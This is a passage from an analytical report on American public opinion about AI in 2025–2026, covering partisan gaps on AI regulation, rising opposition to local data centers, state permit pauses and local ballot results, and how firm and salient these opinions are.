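| Immigration | 85% | 9% | 76 | 7% |
| Inflation | 84% | 8% | 76 | 13% |
| The economy | 84% | 9% | 75 | 11% |
| The situation in Venezuela | 83% | 9% | 74 | 9% |
| Lowering prescription drug costs | 75% | 9% | 66 | 19% |
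| Regulating AI | 73% | 8% | 65 | 24% |

AI regulation has the smallest gap, but it is only one point smaller than the gap on drug costs, a difference that rounding could erase. A fuller measure also counts the people who said "worse." On AI, Democrats favored Harris by 69 points and Republicans favored Trump by 60, which puts the parties 129 points apart on a scale that runs to 200. They are 137 points apart on drug costs and between 144 and 153 on the other six issues. AI still has the smallest gap, by a slightly clearer margin, but both AI and drug costs divide the parties less than the other issues do.

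A gap of 65 points is also very large. ScienceBlog nevertheless reported that the party gap on AI regulation "shrinks to almost nothing" and that Democrats, independents and Republicans wanted more regulation in "roughly equal measure," although the figures were as far apart as 77 and 53 percent. The article seems to have confused two questions. It contrasted AI with other issues on which the gap was "between 65 and 76 percentage points," but those figures come from the Harris question, and the 65 is the figure for AI itself, as the article correctly reports a few paragraphs later.

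People asked to compare two leaders can choose the one they prefer without judging a policy, even if they know nothing about either leader's plans. Few respondents could have known in detail how Harris would have dealt with Venezuela, but the parties were 74 points apart on that question. "Better" is also ambiguous for AI, since one person might mean stricter rules and another lighter ones.

Fifty-three percent of Republicans said the government had done too little about AI, but only 8 percent thought Harris would have regulated it better. Therefore, at least 45 percent of Republicans wanted more regulation but did not think Harris would have done a better job.

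The Harris question therefore supports a narrower conclusion than APPC drew from it. Party loyalty influenced comparisons of the two leaders a little less on AI than on most other issues, but this does not show that Americans disagree less about AI policy than about, say, immigration policy. To show that, APPC would have had to ask, for all eight issues, whether the government had done too little, too much or about the right amount.

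Other researchers describe AI as relatively unpolarized. University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026) calls it "not a polarized issue," though it found that the parties differed in how much they trusted scientists to keep the public's interests in mind. In December 2025, Navigator Research found that favorable views of AI outnumbered unfavorable ones by 17 points among Republicans and 2 points among Democrats. Among independents, unfavorable views led by 8 points. Navigator judged the party divide to be smaller than on most issues.

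### A new issue without settled party lines

APPC suggests that views on AI are less polarized because the issue is new to politics and the parties have not yet taken fixed positions. APPC's Matt Levendusky said the public "is waiting to see what politicians will do."

The reasoning is that most people don't have time to work out a position on every issue, so they often take their cue from politicians they trust. Those cues have been clear for years on immigration but few and contradictory on AI, with Republican politicians on both sides of the argument over state laws. It fits this account that 24 percent of respondents said Harris would have handled AI regulation about the same as Trump, the largest share for any of the eight issues. But some of them may have chosen that answer because they had no idea what she would have done. Drug costs had the next largest share, at 19 percent, and politicians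 have argued about them for decades, so the newness of an issue cannot be the only reason people see little difference between two leaders.

If Levendusky is right, the parties' views should diverge as politicians take sides. Several surveys have asked the same question more than once, so this prediction can be checked.

Anderson and Bishop (2025), in *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*, found that 51 percent of Democrats and 50 percent of Republicans were more concerned than excited about AI in June 2025. Two years earlier, the share had been about 13 points higher among Republicans than among Democrats. The gap closed as Republican concern fell and Democratic concern rose.

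Parties whose views are moving in opposite directions may be about to switch positions, however, as they have on other questions. Rutgers University reports that Democrats were more confident than Republicans in late 2024 that AI would act in the public interest. By the summer of 2026 Republicans were more confident, by almost the same margin, while the public's overall confidence had barely changed. The surveys by Gottfried and colleagues show a similar reversal in confidence that the government can regulate AI. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that liberals and conservatives were about equally concerned in 2023 that AI could end humanity, but no longer are.

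| Question | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI (Anderson and Bishop) | 2023: Democrats 46%, Republicans 59% | 2025: Democrats 51%, Republicans 50% |
| Little or no confidence in government to regulate AI (Gottfried and colleagues) | 2024: Democrats 54%, Republicans 70% | 2026: Democrats 74%, Republicans 61% |
| Little or no confidence in U.S. companies to develop AI responsibly (Gottfried and colleagues) | 2024: Democrats 59%, Republicans 60% | 2026: Democrats 65%, Republicans 53% |
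| Confident that AI will act in the public interest (Rutgers University) | 2024: Democrats 56%, Republicans 45% | 2026: Democrats 44%, Republicans 56% |
| Concerned that AI could end humanity (YouGov) | 2023: liberals 42%, conservatives 45% | 2026: liberals 61%, conservatives 44% |

In every row, Democrats or liberals became warier of AI relative to the other side, by between 13 and 29 points. Whether that counts as growing polarization depends on where the two sides started. On the Rutgers question, the parties changed places, but the gap stayed about the same size, at 11 points in 2024 and 12 in 2026. On AI companies and the end of humanity, the two sides were nearly level at first and then moved apart. On concern about AI in daily life, the shift closed a gap. Pew Research Center asked that question again in June 2026, but its article breaks the results down by age and not by party, so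 it does not show whether Democrats are now more concerned than Republicans.

### Following the president or following the issue

The reversal in confidence in government probably has little to do with AI. Between 2024 and 2026 the presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican, and people tend to trust a government run by their own side. AP-NORC's *State of the facts 2026* (2026) found a larger reversal in trust in federal agencies generally. The share of Republicans with a good deal of trust in them rose from 26 to 49 percent, while the share of Democrats fell from 72 to 41 percent.

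A survey from March 2025, two months into Trump's term, already showed this pattern. Anderson and Bishop report that 54 percent of Republicans and 36 percent of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, while about a third of Republicans and 54 percent of Democrats trusted the European Union to do so.

If confidence in the government's handling of AI depends on who is president, then part of the 24-point gap between the parties on "too little" probably does too. Under a Democratic president, more Republicans might say the government had done too little, and more Democrats might be satisfied. Nobody can check this with APPC's data, because both waves took place under Trump.

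A change of president explains the other reversals less directly, because companies and chatbots are not part of the government, though people may still connect them with it. In the Harris Poll's reputation ranking of 100 prominent brands, Republicans rated OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, 1 point higher than Democrats did in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026 (Axios, 2026). Anthropic, a rival AI company, had a party gap of only 1 point. It had angered the Trump administration by refusing to remove safeguards against the use of its technology for mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. Differences like these would appear if people judged AI companies partly by how well they got on with the president, but two companies are weak evidence for that explanation.

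Republicans also seem to have warmed to AI more than Democrats have. In the same poll, 44 percent of Republicans and 35 percent of Democrats said their opinion of AI had become more positive over the past year.

### Signs of a wider gap by September

The latest polls suggest that the parties were further apart by the autumn of 2026, though none proves it. In early May, YouGov's *Most Americans say artificial intelligence (AI) development moving too fast* (2026) found that 77 percent of Democrats and 68 percent of Republicans thought AI was moving too fast, a gap of 9 points. YouGov (2026) found a gap of 5 points around the end of that month, and another YouGov poll found one of 12 points in late July. The Associated Press poll in September found a gap of 22 points.

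The first three gaps are similar enough that chance could explain the differences. The jump to 22 may partly reflect a change of pollster and the switch from YouGov's opt-in panel to one recruited at random. In all four polls, most Republicans thought AI was moving too fast, so even if the gap widened, majorities in both parties still held that view.

The parties differed more on how serious AI's risks are. According to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53 percent of Democrats, 45 percent of independents and 29 percent of Republicans considered them "very serious" in a poll of September 18 to 21. The 24-point gap between Democrats and Republicans is as wide as the one APPC found on regulation in spring. These figures cover only the strongest answer, so the other 71 percent of Republicans include any who consider the risks fairly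 serious.

The best evidence that party lines on AI have not yet settled is that neither party is clearly more trusted on the issue. In the September Associated Press poll, 23 percent trusted the Democrats to do a better job, 21 percent trusted the Republicans and 39 percent trusted neither. Ortutay and Sanders report that nearly two in ten trusted both equally. Only about half of each party's supporters thought their party would handle AI better, and roughly three in ten trusted neither. Just 31 percent of adults approved of how President Trump was dealing with AI.

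Party loyalty looks much stronger when a poll doesn't offer "neither" as an answer. Fox News' *Meta's $600B AI investment could reshape jobs and America's workforce* (2026) reports that when voters had to choose in April which party would handle AI better, 51 percent chose the Democrats and 46 percent the Republicans, with 84 percent of Republicans choosing their own party. The Associated Press poll has no matching question on other issues, so some of those who answered "neither" may distrust both parties on everything. But a large share of the Republicans who choose their party when they have only two options would apparently prefer to choose neither.

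## Opposition to data centers nearby

A data center is a building that houses computers and the power and cooling equipment they need. AI companies use very large ones to train models and answer users' requests. This demand has driven the construction of warehouse-sized sites, according to the Congressional Research Service, which Ballotpedia cites in *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026*.

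In both waves, SSRS asked people whether they would oppose or support "the construction of new data centers in your area." The Annenberg Public Policy Center reports that opposition rose from 49 percent in spring to 61 percent in summer, while support fell from 21 to 14 percent. The rest chose neither. Of the opinions about AI that the center measured in both waves, only this one clearly changed.

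Strong opponents account for the whole increase in opposition. Their share rose from 31 to 44 percent, while the share who "somewhat" opposed construction fell from 18 to 16 percent. Some mild opponents probably became strong opponents as people who had been neutral or supportive came to oppose construction.

### One change, measured two ways

Across the two full samples, APPC found that opposition was 11.8 points higher in summer than in the earlier survey (95 percent interval, 6.9 to 16.6). Among the 1,241 people who answered both times, opposition rose 12.5 points (9.0 to 16.1). Support fell 6.9 points across the full samples and 7.1 points among those who answered both times.

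Eighty-nine people from the spring survey did not return in the summer, and 79 people in the summer sample had not taken part in the spring. If the newcomers had been unusually opposed to data centers, or the dropouts unusually supportive, opposition would have risen more in the whole samples than among the people who answered twice. It did not, so the rise came from people changing their answers.

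The second figure does not independently confirm the first, however, since 94 percent of the summer sample had also answered in spring. Panel conditioning is also possible, because being asked about data centers in March may have led some people to notice the subject afterwards. But opposition has also grown in polls that do not use APPC's panel. In Change Research's *Opposition to Data Centers Has Grown Sharply Since 2025* (2026), the share of registered voters opposed to building data centers in their local area rose from 52 percent in December 2025 to 65 percent in April 2026.

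### Who opposes them

The table uses APPC's August sorting of respondents by party for both waves.

| Group | Oppose, spring | Oppose, summer | Support, spring | Support, summer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 57% | 69% | 16% | 10% |
| Independents | 51% | 53% | 19% | 14% |
| Republicans | 39% | 54% | 28% | 19% |
| Ages 18–29 | 58% | 70% | 10% | 8% |
| Ages 30–49 | 52% | 60% | 19% | 14% |
| Ages 50–64 | 45% | 58% | 23% | 17% |
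| Ages 65 and over | 41% | 57% | 33% | 17% |
| Non-users of AI | 53% | 64% | 18% | 11% |
| Light users | 48% | 60% | 19% | 14% |
| Heavy users | 48% | 60% | 26% | 17% |

Opposition rose by similar amounts among Republicans and Democrats, so the gap between them stayed at 15 to 18 points. Opponents may not have been a majority of Republicans in summer, because a margin of error of about 5.6 points puts the true figure between 48 and 60 percent. But they clearly outnumbered Republican supporters, by almost three to one. Opposition among independents appears to have hardly changed, although each wave included only about 160 of them, too few to rule out a rise as large as everyone else's.

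In its August press release, the Annenberg Public Policy Center described the age pattern as a reversal of the usual one, in which younger people are more receptive to new technology. The pattern is less surprising given that adults under 30 were also the most likely to expect AI to negatively affect the country, the environment and household utility costs. Support for local construction fell furthest in the oldest group, where it halved, but the apparent narrowing of the age gap is within sampling error.

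### A different opinion from pessimism about AI

The share of people who expected AI to harm the country fell by 2.4 points, which is within sampling error. It should have risen if people had turned against data centers because they had turned against AI.

Opposition to local data centers varied little with AI use. In the summer, non-users were 25 points more likely than heavy users to expect AI to have a bad effect on the country, but only 4 points more likely to oppose a local data center (64 percent against 60). Opposition rose by 11 or 12 points in all three usage groups.

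Many Americans evidently oppose local data centers without expecting AI to harm the country. Since 61 percent opposed the centers in summer and 39 percent expected harm, at least 21 percent (using the unrounded figures) held only the first view. Among heavy users, at least 31 percent did.

### Bills, water and quality of life

Local critics complain that data centers are noisy, lower property values, use too much energy and water, and raise utility bills, according to Desjardins and Anderson's *How data centers became a major issue in the midterms*. Polls give some idea of how common these worries are, but less of which ones turn people against a project.

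Energy is the concern that comes up most often. When Change Research asked voters an open-ended question in March 2025, nearly a third of those who gave a substantive response mentioned energy demand. In December, 65 percent said they were "very concerned" about the effect of data centers' electricity use on energy prices, compared with 55 percent for grid reliability and 51 percent for water, land and other local resources. The March answers are better evidence of what people think of unprompted, because respondents in December only rated concerns that were listed for them.

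Concern about bills cannot explain all of the opposition. In APPC's spring wave, 49 percent of people opposed a local data center, while 38 percent expected AI to be bad for household utility costs. So at least 11 percent opposed a local data center without expecting AI to raise utility bills.

Stephen Ansolabehere, a political scientist at Harvard, tried to measure how much each belief matters. The Salata Institute's *On data centers, local vibes matter more than electricity prices* (2026) describes his survey of 1,000 Americans, which YouGov conducted in November 2025. Respondents predicted how a large data center nearby would affect local quality of life, the economy, long-term employment, pollution and electricity prices. Sixty-six percent expected higher electricity prices and 58 percent expected more pollution, but nearly two-thirds expected long-term jobs and about as many expected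 economic growth.

He then compared these beliefs with support for the project. People who thought a data center would lower electricity prices were 36 points more likely to support one than people who thought it would raise them. When he accounted for the other four beliefs, that difference shrank by about half. Beliefs about quality of life mattered nearly three times as much as any other belief, and the others mattered about equally.

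This result probably overstates the role of quality of life as a separate reason. The phrase can cover noise, traffic, pollution, jobs and money, so its estimated effect in a statistical model will include some of the effect of each. It is also close to an overall opinion of the project, because people who already dislike the idea of a data center will naturally say that it would make the area a worse place to live. The study does show that solving the electricity problem alone would leave many objections unresolved.

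Ansolabehere also asked about other kinds of projects and converted the answers to a scale from 0 (strong opposition) to 1 (strong support). Petrochemical plants scored 0.37, data centers 0.51, car factories 0.57 and e-commerce warehouses 0.61. He concluded that people judge data centers as they judge other big developments. That may have been true in November 2025, but in APPC's survey the following summer, opponents of data centers outnumbered supporters by more than four to one. It is unknown whether warehouses and factories also lost support.

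### Distrust, and the word "AI"

Some of the hostility may be aimed at the companies. In a discussion reported in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026), Stanford law professor Nathaniel Persily connected it to a longstanding distrust of large technology firms, particularly social media platforms. He also cautioned against dismissing complaints about bills and water as irrational. The Republican pollster Brent Buchanan recalled people in focus groups calling data centers "soulless" buildings where "nobody actually works." Some wondered whether the sites would help companies collect more of their personal information. When he explained that data centers also run navigation apps and Netflix, some answered that those already worked fine.

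Focus groups show how people reason, but they are too small to show how common that reasoning is. Quinnipiac found that 74 percent had little or no trust in AI companies' leaders. This makes distrust a plausible cause of the opposition, though the finding does not show that the two are linked.

Change Research tested whether the link to AI increases opposition to data centers. In April 2026 it surveyed 2,702 registered voters using two versions of its question. One described data centers as powering technologies "such as artificial intelligence (AI)," and the other described them as facilities that store information and process data. Opposition to building them across the country was 55 percent when the question mentioned AI and 51 percent when it didn't. If each version went to half the sample, chance alone could produce a gap of about 4 points. The wording made almost no difference to views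 on building in the local area or near people's homes.

This suggests that people object to a nearby data center whether or not they are reminded what it is for. AI may still matter to them, because many voters had already heard data centers and AI discussed together and would have made the connection themselves. APPC's question does not mention AI either, though it came in a series of questions about AI.

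Support for data centers can depend on the purpose pollsters give for them. In a poll by the Rainey Center, a think tank, 60 percent of voters supported building data centers to keep email storage free, but fewer supported building them for AI (*Data Centers*, 2026). The email question mentions a service people already enjoy and would not like to pay for, so its wording is more favorable to data centers than Change Research's neutral description.

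### The case for building

Supporters argue that data centers bring investment, construction work and tax revenue to places that need them. President Trump said that if he were a mayor or governor he would "absolutely want" one because of the jobs and taxes. Desjardins and Anderson report that data centers create local jobs, but fewer than the industry's advocates claim. The tax revenue depends on the deal made with local government. According to a report that appeared alongside The Gilmer Mirror's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers* (2026), Texas cities and counties were forgoing $1 billion in local taxes on data centers in exchange for minimal job guarantees.

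The main reply to worries about electricity bills is that companies can supply their own power. On March 4, 2026, several large developers signed the Ratepayer Protection Pledge, promising to pay the full cost of the new power generation they need. The pledge is voluntary and has no legal enforcement.

Rainey Center tested these arguments on 1,010 registered voters in May. After each statement, it asked whether the information made people more or less supportive of data centers:

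| What voters heard | More supportive minus less supportive |
|---|---|
| Local grid upgrades that benefit all residents | +33 points |
| Data centers reuse their cooling water for up to ten years | +31 points |
| Companies invest in infrastructure, community funds and jobs | +28 points |
| Companies must build their own power supply | +22 points |

The center concludes that the opposition rests on misinformation that "crumbles when voters get the facts," but its poll cannot support that conclusion. Respondents heard only favorable statements, and the center had no comparison group that heard opposing statements or no statements. A person who moved from strong to mild opposition would also answer "more supportive." The questions the center published do not include a second overall rating of data centers after the messages, which would have shown whether anyone changed sides.

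Some of the statements were also contestable. Voters were told that companies "are required" to build their own power supply, although a later question described the pledge as voluntary. Another message, which produced a net gain of 37 points, claimed that new data centers bring their own power instead of drawing from the grid. But *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit* (Office of the Texas Governor, 2026) reports that in August the Texas grid operator had requests for more than 474 gigawatts of new connections, over five times the state's record demand. About 90 percent of that was for data centers. Developers may never build many of these projects, but they wanted access to the grid.

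Sixty-six percent of respondents supported making data center operators sign agreements on local hiring, infrastructure and payments before construction. Sixty-one percent wanted Congress to make the companies' power pledge binding, while 15 percent thought the voluntary version was enough. Only 9 percent had heard that companies had signed the pledge, so it has had little chance to change opinion.

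When told that companies might otherwise build data centers abroad, including in China, 48 percent of voters still put local concerns about electricity and water first. Another 28 percent wanted to make it easier to build in the United States.

### Distance in the question

"In your area" could mean the next street or the next county. Change Research asked about three distances in each of its polls, which makes it possible to see how much location matters:

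| Date | Across the United States: support / oppose | Local area: support / oppose | Near your home: support / oppose |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 65% / 14% | 51% / 26% | 37% / 40% |
| December 2025 | 45% / 42% | 36% / 52% | 23% / 64% |
| April 2026 | 36% / 53% | 25–26% / 65% | 17–18% / 73–74% |

Many people object to having a data center close by. In April, opposition was about 20 points higher for a site near home than for construction in general. But wanting data centers built elsewhere cannot explain why opposition grew, because opposition to building them across the country rose 39 points in 13 months, the same increase as for local construction.

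In Change Research's April poll, 65 percent opposed a local data center, compared with 49 percent in APPC's spring wave a few weeks earlier. Most of the difference seems to come from APPC's middle answer, "neither," which 30 percent chose. Among people who took a side, opposition was 72 percent in Change Research's poll and 70 percent in APPC's. APPC's figure rose to 81 percent by summer.

Comparing responses to different distances across pollsters can be misleading. Washington Examiner's *Democrats lead opposition to data centers* reports a Politico and Public First poll that asked about development within 3 miles of people's homes. Fifty-three percent of 2024 Harris voters and 33 percent of Trump voters opposed it. Change Research found roughly 20 points more opposition in each party, even though it asked about the "local area," which could extend farther than 3 miles. Differences in the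 polls' dates, samples or answer choices must have mattered more than the distance.

### New York and Texas pause construction

On July 14, Governor Kathy Hochul made New York the first state to pause large data centers. Her order suspended discretionary state environmental permits for sites able to use 50 megawatts or more (Foley, *New York just pressed pause on large data center permitting*, 2026). The pause lasts until a state agency finishes studying the effects on the grid, water, air and host communities. Hochul expects this to take about a year, but the order sets no deadline. In June, the legislature had passed its own bill with a one-year moratorium (King, *Hochul order puts large data centers on hold in NY*, 2026). That bill had not yet reached the governor in early December. Dalban reports in *New York Lawmakers Say the State’s Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t Go Far* (2026) that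 lawmakers wanted stricter rules than her order provides.

In Texas, Governor Greg Abbott halted new grid connections for data centers on August 3 until regulators had audited every project. On September 21 he told the state's environmental agency to stop approving permits. The Gilmer Mirror reports that the agency approved some construction permits anyway, then suspended them and shut down its automated filing system after two advocacy groups noticed the approvals. Abbott lost reelection on November 3 to Gina Hinojosa, a Democrat who had promised to keep approvals paused until the legislature passed new laws. Ten days later his office told the agency that the grid operator had finished collecting information on community impacts, and permit reviews resumed. The operator's full findings are not due until December 10.

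These pauses cannot explain much of the rise that APPC measured. Hochul signed her order five days before the summer interviews ended, and Abbott acted two weeks after they ended. The governors were more likely responding to public opinion. Abbott had welcomed data centers the year before, and Hinojosa called his change of position an election ploy. But Texas also had a practical reason to act, given the size of the requests to its grid.

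### Forty of 41 local votes

Voters gave a more direct answer on November 3, when 41 local ballot contests concerned data centers. The side against development won 40 of them, according to Bonatesta (2026), in *Voters favored limiting data center development*:

| Measure and result | Contests | States |
|---|---|---|
| Full bans, approved | 5 | Ohio 3, California 1, Florida 1 |
| Partial bans, approved | 12 | Ohio 8, Kansas 3, Maine 1 |
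| Six-month moratoriums, approved | 3 | Maine 3 |
| Zoning, voter-approval or financial requirements, approved | 5 | Ohio 4, Wisconsin 1 |
| Non-binding statements of opposition, approved | 2 | Illinois 2 |
| Non-binding statements of support, defeated | 7 | Illinois 5, New Jersey 1, Ohio 1 |
| Rezoning and other steps toward development, defeated | 6 | Ohio 5, Nevada 1 |
| Review requirement, defeated | 1 | North Dakota 1 |

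The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a review requirement that would also have covered other kinds of development. Six local votes earlier in the year had all gone against data centers too.

Most of these votes had legal consequences, which survey answers do not, so they are a harder test of opinion. But a town usually votes on data centers because a developer has proposed one and enough residents dislike it to organize, so the places that voted are not a representative sample of the country. In Wilmington, Ohio, opponents of a proposed $6 billion project needed 1,122 valid signatures to challenge its rezoning, and Ballotpedia reports that they filed 1,529. Towns where residents welcomed a data center, or where no developer wanted to build, had no reason to hold a vote.

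Local law also affects which places appear on the list. Opponents in Independence, Missouri, tried to force a referendum on tax incentives for a data center, but a judge ruled that the ordinance was not subject to one. Ohio had 21 of the 41 contests and Illinois had seven. Four of the 41 were rezoning votes in Wilmington on the same project.

Counting the victories of data center opponents exaggerates how united voters were, because a side needs only a majority to win. In Port Washington, Wisconsin, a measure requiring voter approval for large tax-incentive districts passed earlier in the year by 66 percent to 34. If opponents had that lead in every town, they would win every contest even though about a third of voters disagreed with them.

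In a statewide October poll by Bowling Green State University, 71 percent of Ohioans favored a temporary ban on new data centers (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*). Opposition in Ohio therefore extends well beyond the towns that held votes. It may be weaker in states with fewer projects. In the discussion Mills reported, Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns in 2026, warned against treating local opposition as a national mandate, because some parts of the country want economic development.

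## How firm these opinions are and whether they decide votes

In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's May press release, Matt Levendusky said that public concern about AI offered "real potential rewards to either party" if that party could convince people it had the right approach. For a party to win votes this way, people must have real opinions about AI, not just give the interviewer an answer, and those opinions must last until they vote and matter enough to affect their choice. The party must also be able to persuade voters that it would handle the issue better than its opponents.

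There is fairly good evidence that many people's opinions are real and lasted at least from spring to summer. The evidence on whether AI decided many votes in November 2026 is much weaker.

### Answers made up on the spot

The political scientist Philip Converse (1964) argued that many people who have never thought about a survey question make up an answer rather than admit it. He later called these answers "non-attitudes." A single survey cannot detect them, because an invented answer looks the same as a considered one. Interviewing the same people again provides a test, because someone who invents an answer in March may well invent a different one in July.

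Converse used a panel that had answered the same questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On a typical policy question, only about 13 people in 20 took the same side two years later, compared with the 10 in 20 expected if everyone had answered by tossing a coin. The correlations between answers two years apart were mostly between 0.3 and 0.5, on a scale where 0 means the first answers didn't help predict the second and 1 means they predicted them perfectly.

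Converse concluded that some people had fixed opinions and that many others were answering more or less at random. He doubted that people had simply changed their minds in two years, because answers four years apart resembled each other about as much as answers two years apart. Gradual change would have made the answers four years apart less alike.

Other political scientists attribute much of the inconsistency in people's answers to the questions. Someone whose view of AI lies between "somewhat negative" and "equally positive and negative" may choose one answer in spring and the other in summer without having made up either. *Static Stability and Evolving Constraint* analyzed panel surveys from the 1970s, 1990s and 2010s with a method designed to separate people's underlying preferences from the effects of how researchers measure them. It found surprisingly stable preferences in many policy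 areas and called the usual picture of an inconsistent public "overstated and outdated."

### How closely people's two answers matched

The Annenberg Public Policy Center's August topline gives the correlation between people's spring and summer answers to four questions:

| Question | Correlation | People included |
|---|---|---|
| How often they had used AI in the past month | 0.66 | 1,237 |
| AI's expected impact on the United States | 0.64 | 1,089 |
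| How much they had heard about AI | 0.56 | 1,240 |
| New data centers in their area | 0.55 | 1,241 |

As a whole, these answers were far from random. People's forecasts for the country were about as consistent as their reports of how often they had recently used AI.

Both opinion questions also have higher correlations than most of Converse's policy questions, but differences in method favor APPC's results. SSRS waited only about four months between interviews, and Converse used a type of correlation that tends to give lower numbers for the same answers. Opinions about AI still seem no less firm than opinions about the policy disputes of the 1950s, but they are probably less firm than party loyalty, which had a correlation of about 0.7 over two years in Converse's panel.

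Attitudes to immigration are a more recent benchmark. Kustov (2021) found them largely stable in nine panels from the United States and Europe, over a period that included the 2008 recession. Opposition to local data centers, by contrast, rose 12 points between APPC's two waves without any comparable shock.

The 0.64 correlation for AI's impact is probably somewhat too high for the whole public. It leaves out 152 of the 1,241 people who took part in both waves, presumably because they were not sure in at least one, and these people are the most likely to have no real opinion. The data center question had no "not sure" answers, so its correlation of 0.55 covers everyone, including people who chose "neither" because they had never thought about it. The gap between the two correlations therefore does not show that people hold firmer views on AI's impact than on data centers.

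A correlation of 0.55 also has several possible explanations. Perhaps 55 percent of people have a fixed opinion and the rest answer at random. Perhaps everyone has an opinion, but chance accounts for 45 percent of the variation in their answers. Or perhaps people answered accurately both times, but many changed their minds in between.

A third interview would help to separate real change from chance. If answers are equally reliable each time, then:

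reliability = (r₁₂ × r₂₃) / r₁₃

Here r₁₂ is the correlation between answers in the first and second interviews, and r₂₃ and r₁₃ are defined the same way. Reliability is the share of the variation in answers that reflects what people think rather than chance. Suppose r₁₂ and r₂₃ are both 0.55. If r₁₃ is also 0.55, reliability is 0.55 and nobody's underlying opinion has moved, which is the pattern Converse found. If r₁₃ is only 0.30, reliability is about 1 and people really were changing their minds. APPC has published only two waves of these questions, so it cannot yet make this calculation.

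Dias notes in a working paper that people may keep the same opinion over time because it matches what their party's leaders say, not because it reflects their values. Politicians who followed such opinions would be following positions that they or their party's other leaders had promoted. This is less of a worry for AI than for immigration, because party leaders had not agreed on a position on AI for their supporters to copy.

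### A steady total can hide people changing sides

Between spring and summer, the share of people who thought the government had done too little to regulate AI hardly changed, but individuals may still have changed their views. *Deceptively Stable?* (2024) describes how national opinion on abortion appeared steady while groups moved apart. According to an explanation quoted in PsyPost's *Study sheds light on the truth behind the deceptive stability of abortion* (2024), Democrats became more supportive of access at about the same rate as Republicans became more opposed.

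APPC published no correlation for the regulation question. It gives only the average change among people who answered twice, which was +3.4 points, with a 95 percent interval from −0.3 to +7.1. That average could mean that 3.4 percent of people moved to "too little" and nobody moved away from it, or that 30 percent moved to it and 26.6 percent moved away.

The width of the interval makes a rough estimate possible, because more switching produces a wider interval. Count each person who moved to "too little" as +1, each who moved away as −1, and everyone else as 0. Then:

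variance of the changes = (share moving to + share moving away) − (average change)²

This variance takes the place of p(1 − p) in the formula for the margin of error. The interval extends 3.7 points on either side of the average. With 1,241 people and the summer wave's design effect of 1.67, the variance must be about 0.265. About 27 percent of people therefore switched, roughly 15 percent to "too little" and 12 percent away from it. The table gives the same estimate for three answers:

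| Answer | Moved to it | Moved away from it | Gave it both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government has done too little to regulate AI | 15% | 12% | 54% |
| Oppose new data centers in their area | 19% | 7% | 42% |
| AI's impact on the U.S. will be negative | 13% | 14% | 28% |

These figures could be off by several points, because the design effect for individual changes may differ from the one for the whole sample. As a check on the method, it implies a correlation of about 0.50 between people's two answers on opposition to data centers, close to the 0.55 that APPC published for the full range of answers. The implied correlation is about 0.40 for regulation and about 0.45 for a negative forecast, so opinion on regulation was probably no firmer than opinion on AI's impact.

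Over four months, 27 percent of respondents changed their answer to the regulation question. That is a lot for a period in which the overall results barely moved, but it is well below the roughly 44 percent who would have switched if everyone had answered at random in the same overall proportions. Most of those who switched probably moved between "too little" and "about the right amount," since only 8 percent chose "too much" in either wave. That is a smaller change than going from wanting more rules to wanting fewer.

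About half the public said "too little" both times. They are the most likely to have a settled wish for more regulation, and they are fewer than the 65 percent in APPC's headline. People who expected AI to harm the country were less consistent. About a third of those who gave that answer in spring gave a different one in summer, although many may have moved only one step, to the middle.

On data centers, by contrast, nearly three times as many people moved into opposition as moved out of it. If people had been answering at random, about equal numbers would have moved in each direction, so this looks like a real change of opinion.

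### Why polls disagree about how much AI matters

Salience is how much an issue matters to a person compared with other issues, for example when voting. People can have real and lasting opinions about issues that have very little salience for them. Many people would like cheaper postage stamps, but hardly any would choose a senator for that reason.

Jain (2026) gives an extreme example in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*. In a poll of 3,008 registered voters from May 29 to June 3 for The Argument, an online magazine, 27 percent thought AI was likely to cause human extinction. Only 6 percent of all voters ranked AI among their two most important issues. Since 25 percent expected extinction but left AI out of their top two, only about 2 percent expected extinction and included AI. That is about 7 percent of those who expected extinction, barely above the 6 percent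 among all voters.

The "don't care" in the title is an overstatement, because an issue can matter to someone without being in their top two. Jain's explanation is that the danger remains theoretical for people until they see AI affecting their lives. He compares AI with abortion. Polls had shown that ending the constitutional right to abortion would be unpopular, but not how much it would hurt Republicans once it happened.

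AI became a higher priority for voters during 2026. Navigator Research asked registered voters to choose the five issues that the president and Congress should focus on. The share choosing AI rose from 7 percent in December 2025 to 11 percent in August, 16 percent in September and 21 percent in October, the largest increase for any issue. By then AI was level with crime and taxes, but far behind inflation and the cost of living (61 percent), jobs and the economy (44 percent) and health care (41 percent).

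Polls taken around the election seem to disagree about how much AI and data centers mattered to voters. According to Mills, the Republican pollster Brent Buchanan said AI was "literally the bottom option" in his firm Cygnal's post-election polling, with 1 percent naming it as what drove their vote. But CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026), by Jennifer De Pinto, reports exit polls in which data centers were a major factor for over half of voters, though not the most crucial issue. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) describes this majority as voters who called data centers either crucial or a major factor. It also cites an October NBC News poll in which 3 percent named AI data centers as the most important issue facing the country.

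Arranging these results by how many issues people could choose removes most of the contradiction:

| Poll | What voters had to do | Subject | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cygnal, November | Say what drove their vote | AI | 1% |
| NBC News, October | Name the most important issue | AI data centers | 3% |
| The Argument, May–June | Name their top two issues | AI | 6% |
| Navigator, October | Choose five priorities for the president and Congress | AI | 21% |
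| Exit polls, November | Say how much of a factor data centers were | AI data centers | Over 50% |

People can call every issue important when they rate each one separately, but issues compete when people can name only one. If every voter cared most about prices and second most about data centers, none would name data centers as their top issue, but all of them might rate data centers as important.

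Asking voters to choose a single issue can also understate concern about data centers, since a voter who blames them for a higher electricity bill may well answer "the cost of living." Reason makes this argument about the NBC poll, in which cost-of-living issues were the most common top concern. Asking voters to rate an issue can instead overstate concern, because it brings up a subject they might not have thought of and makes it easy to agree that it mattered.

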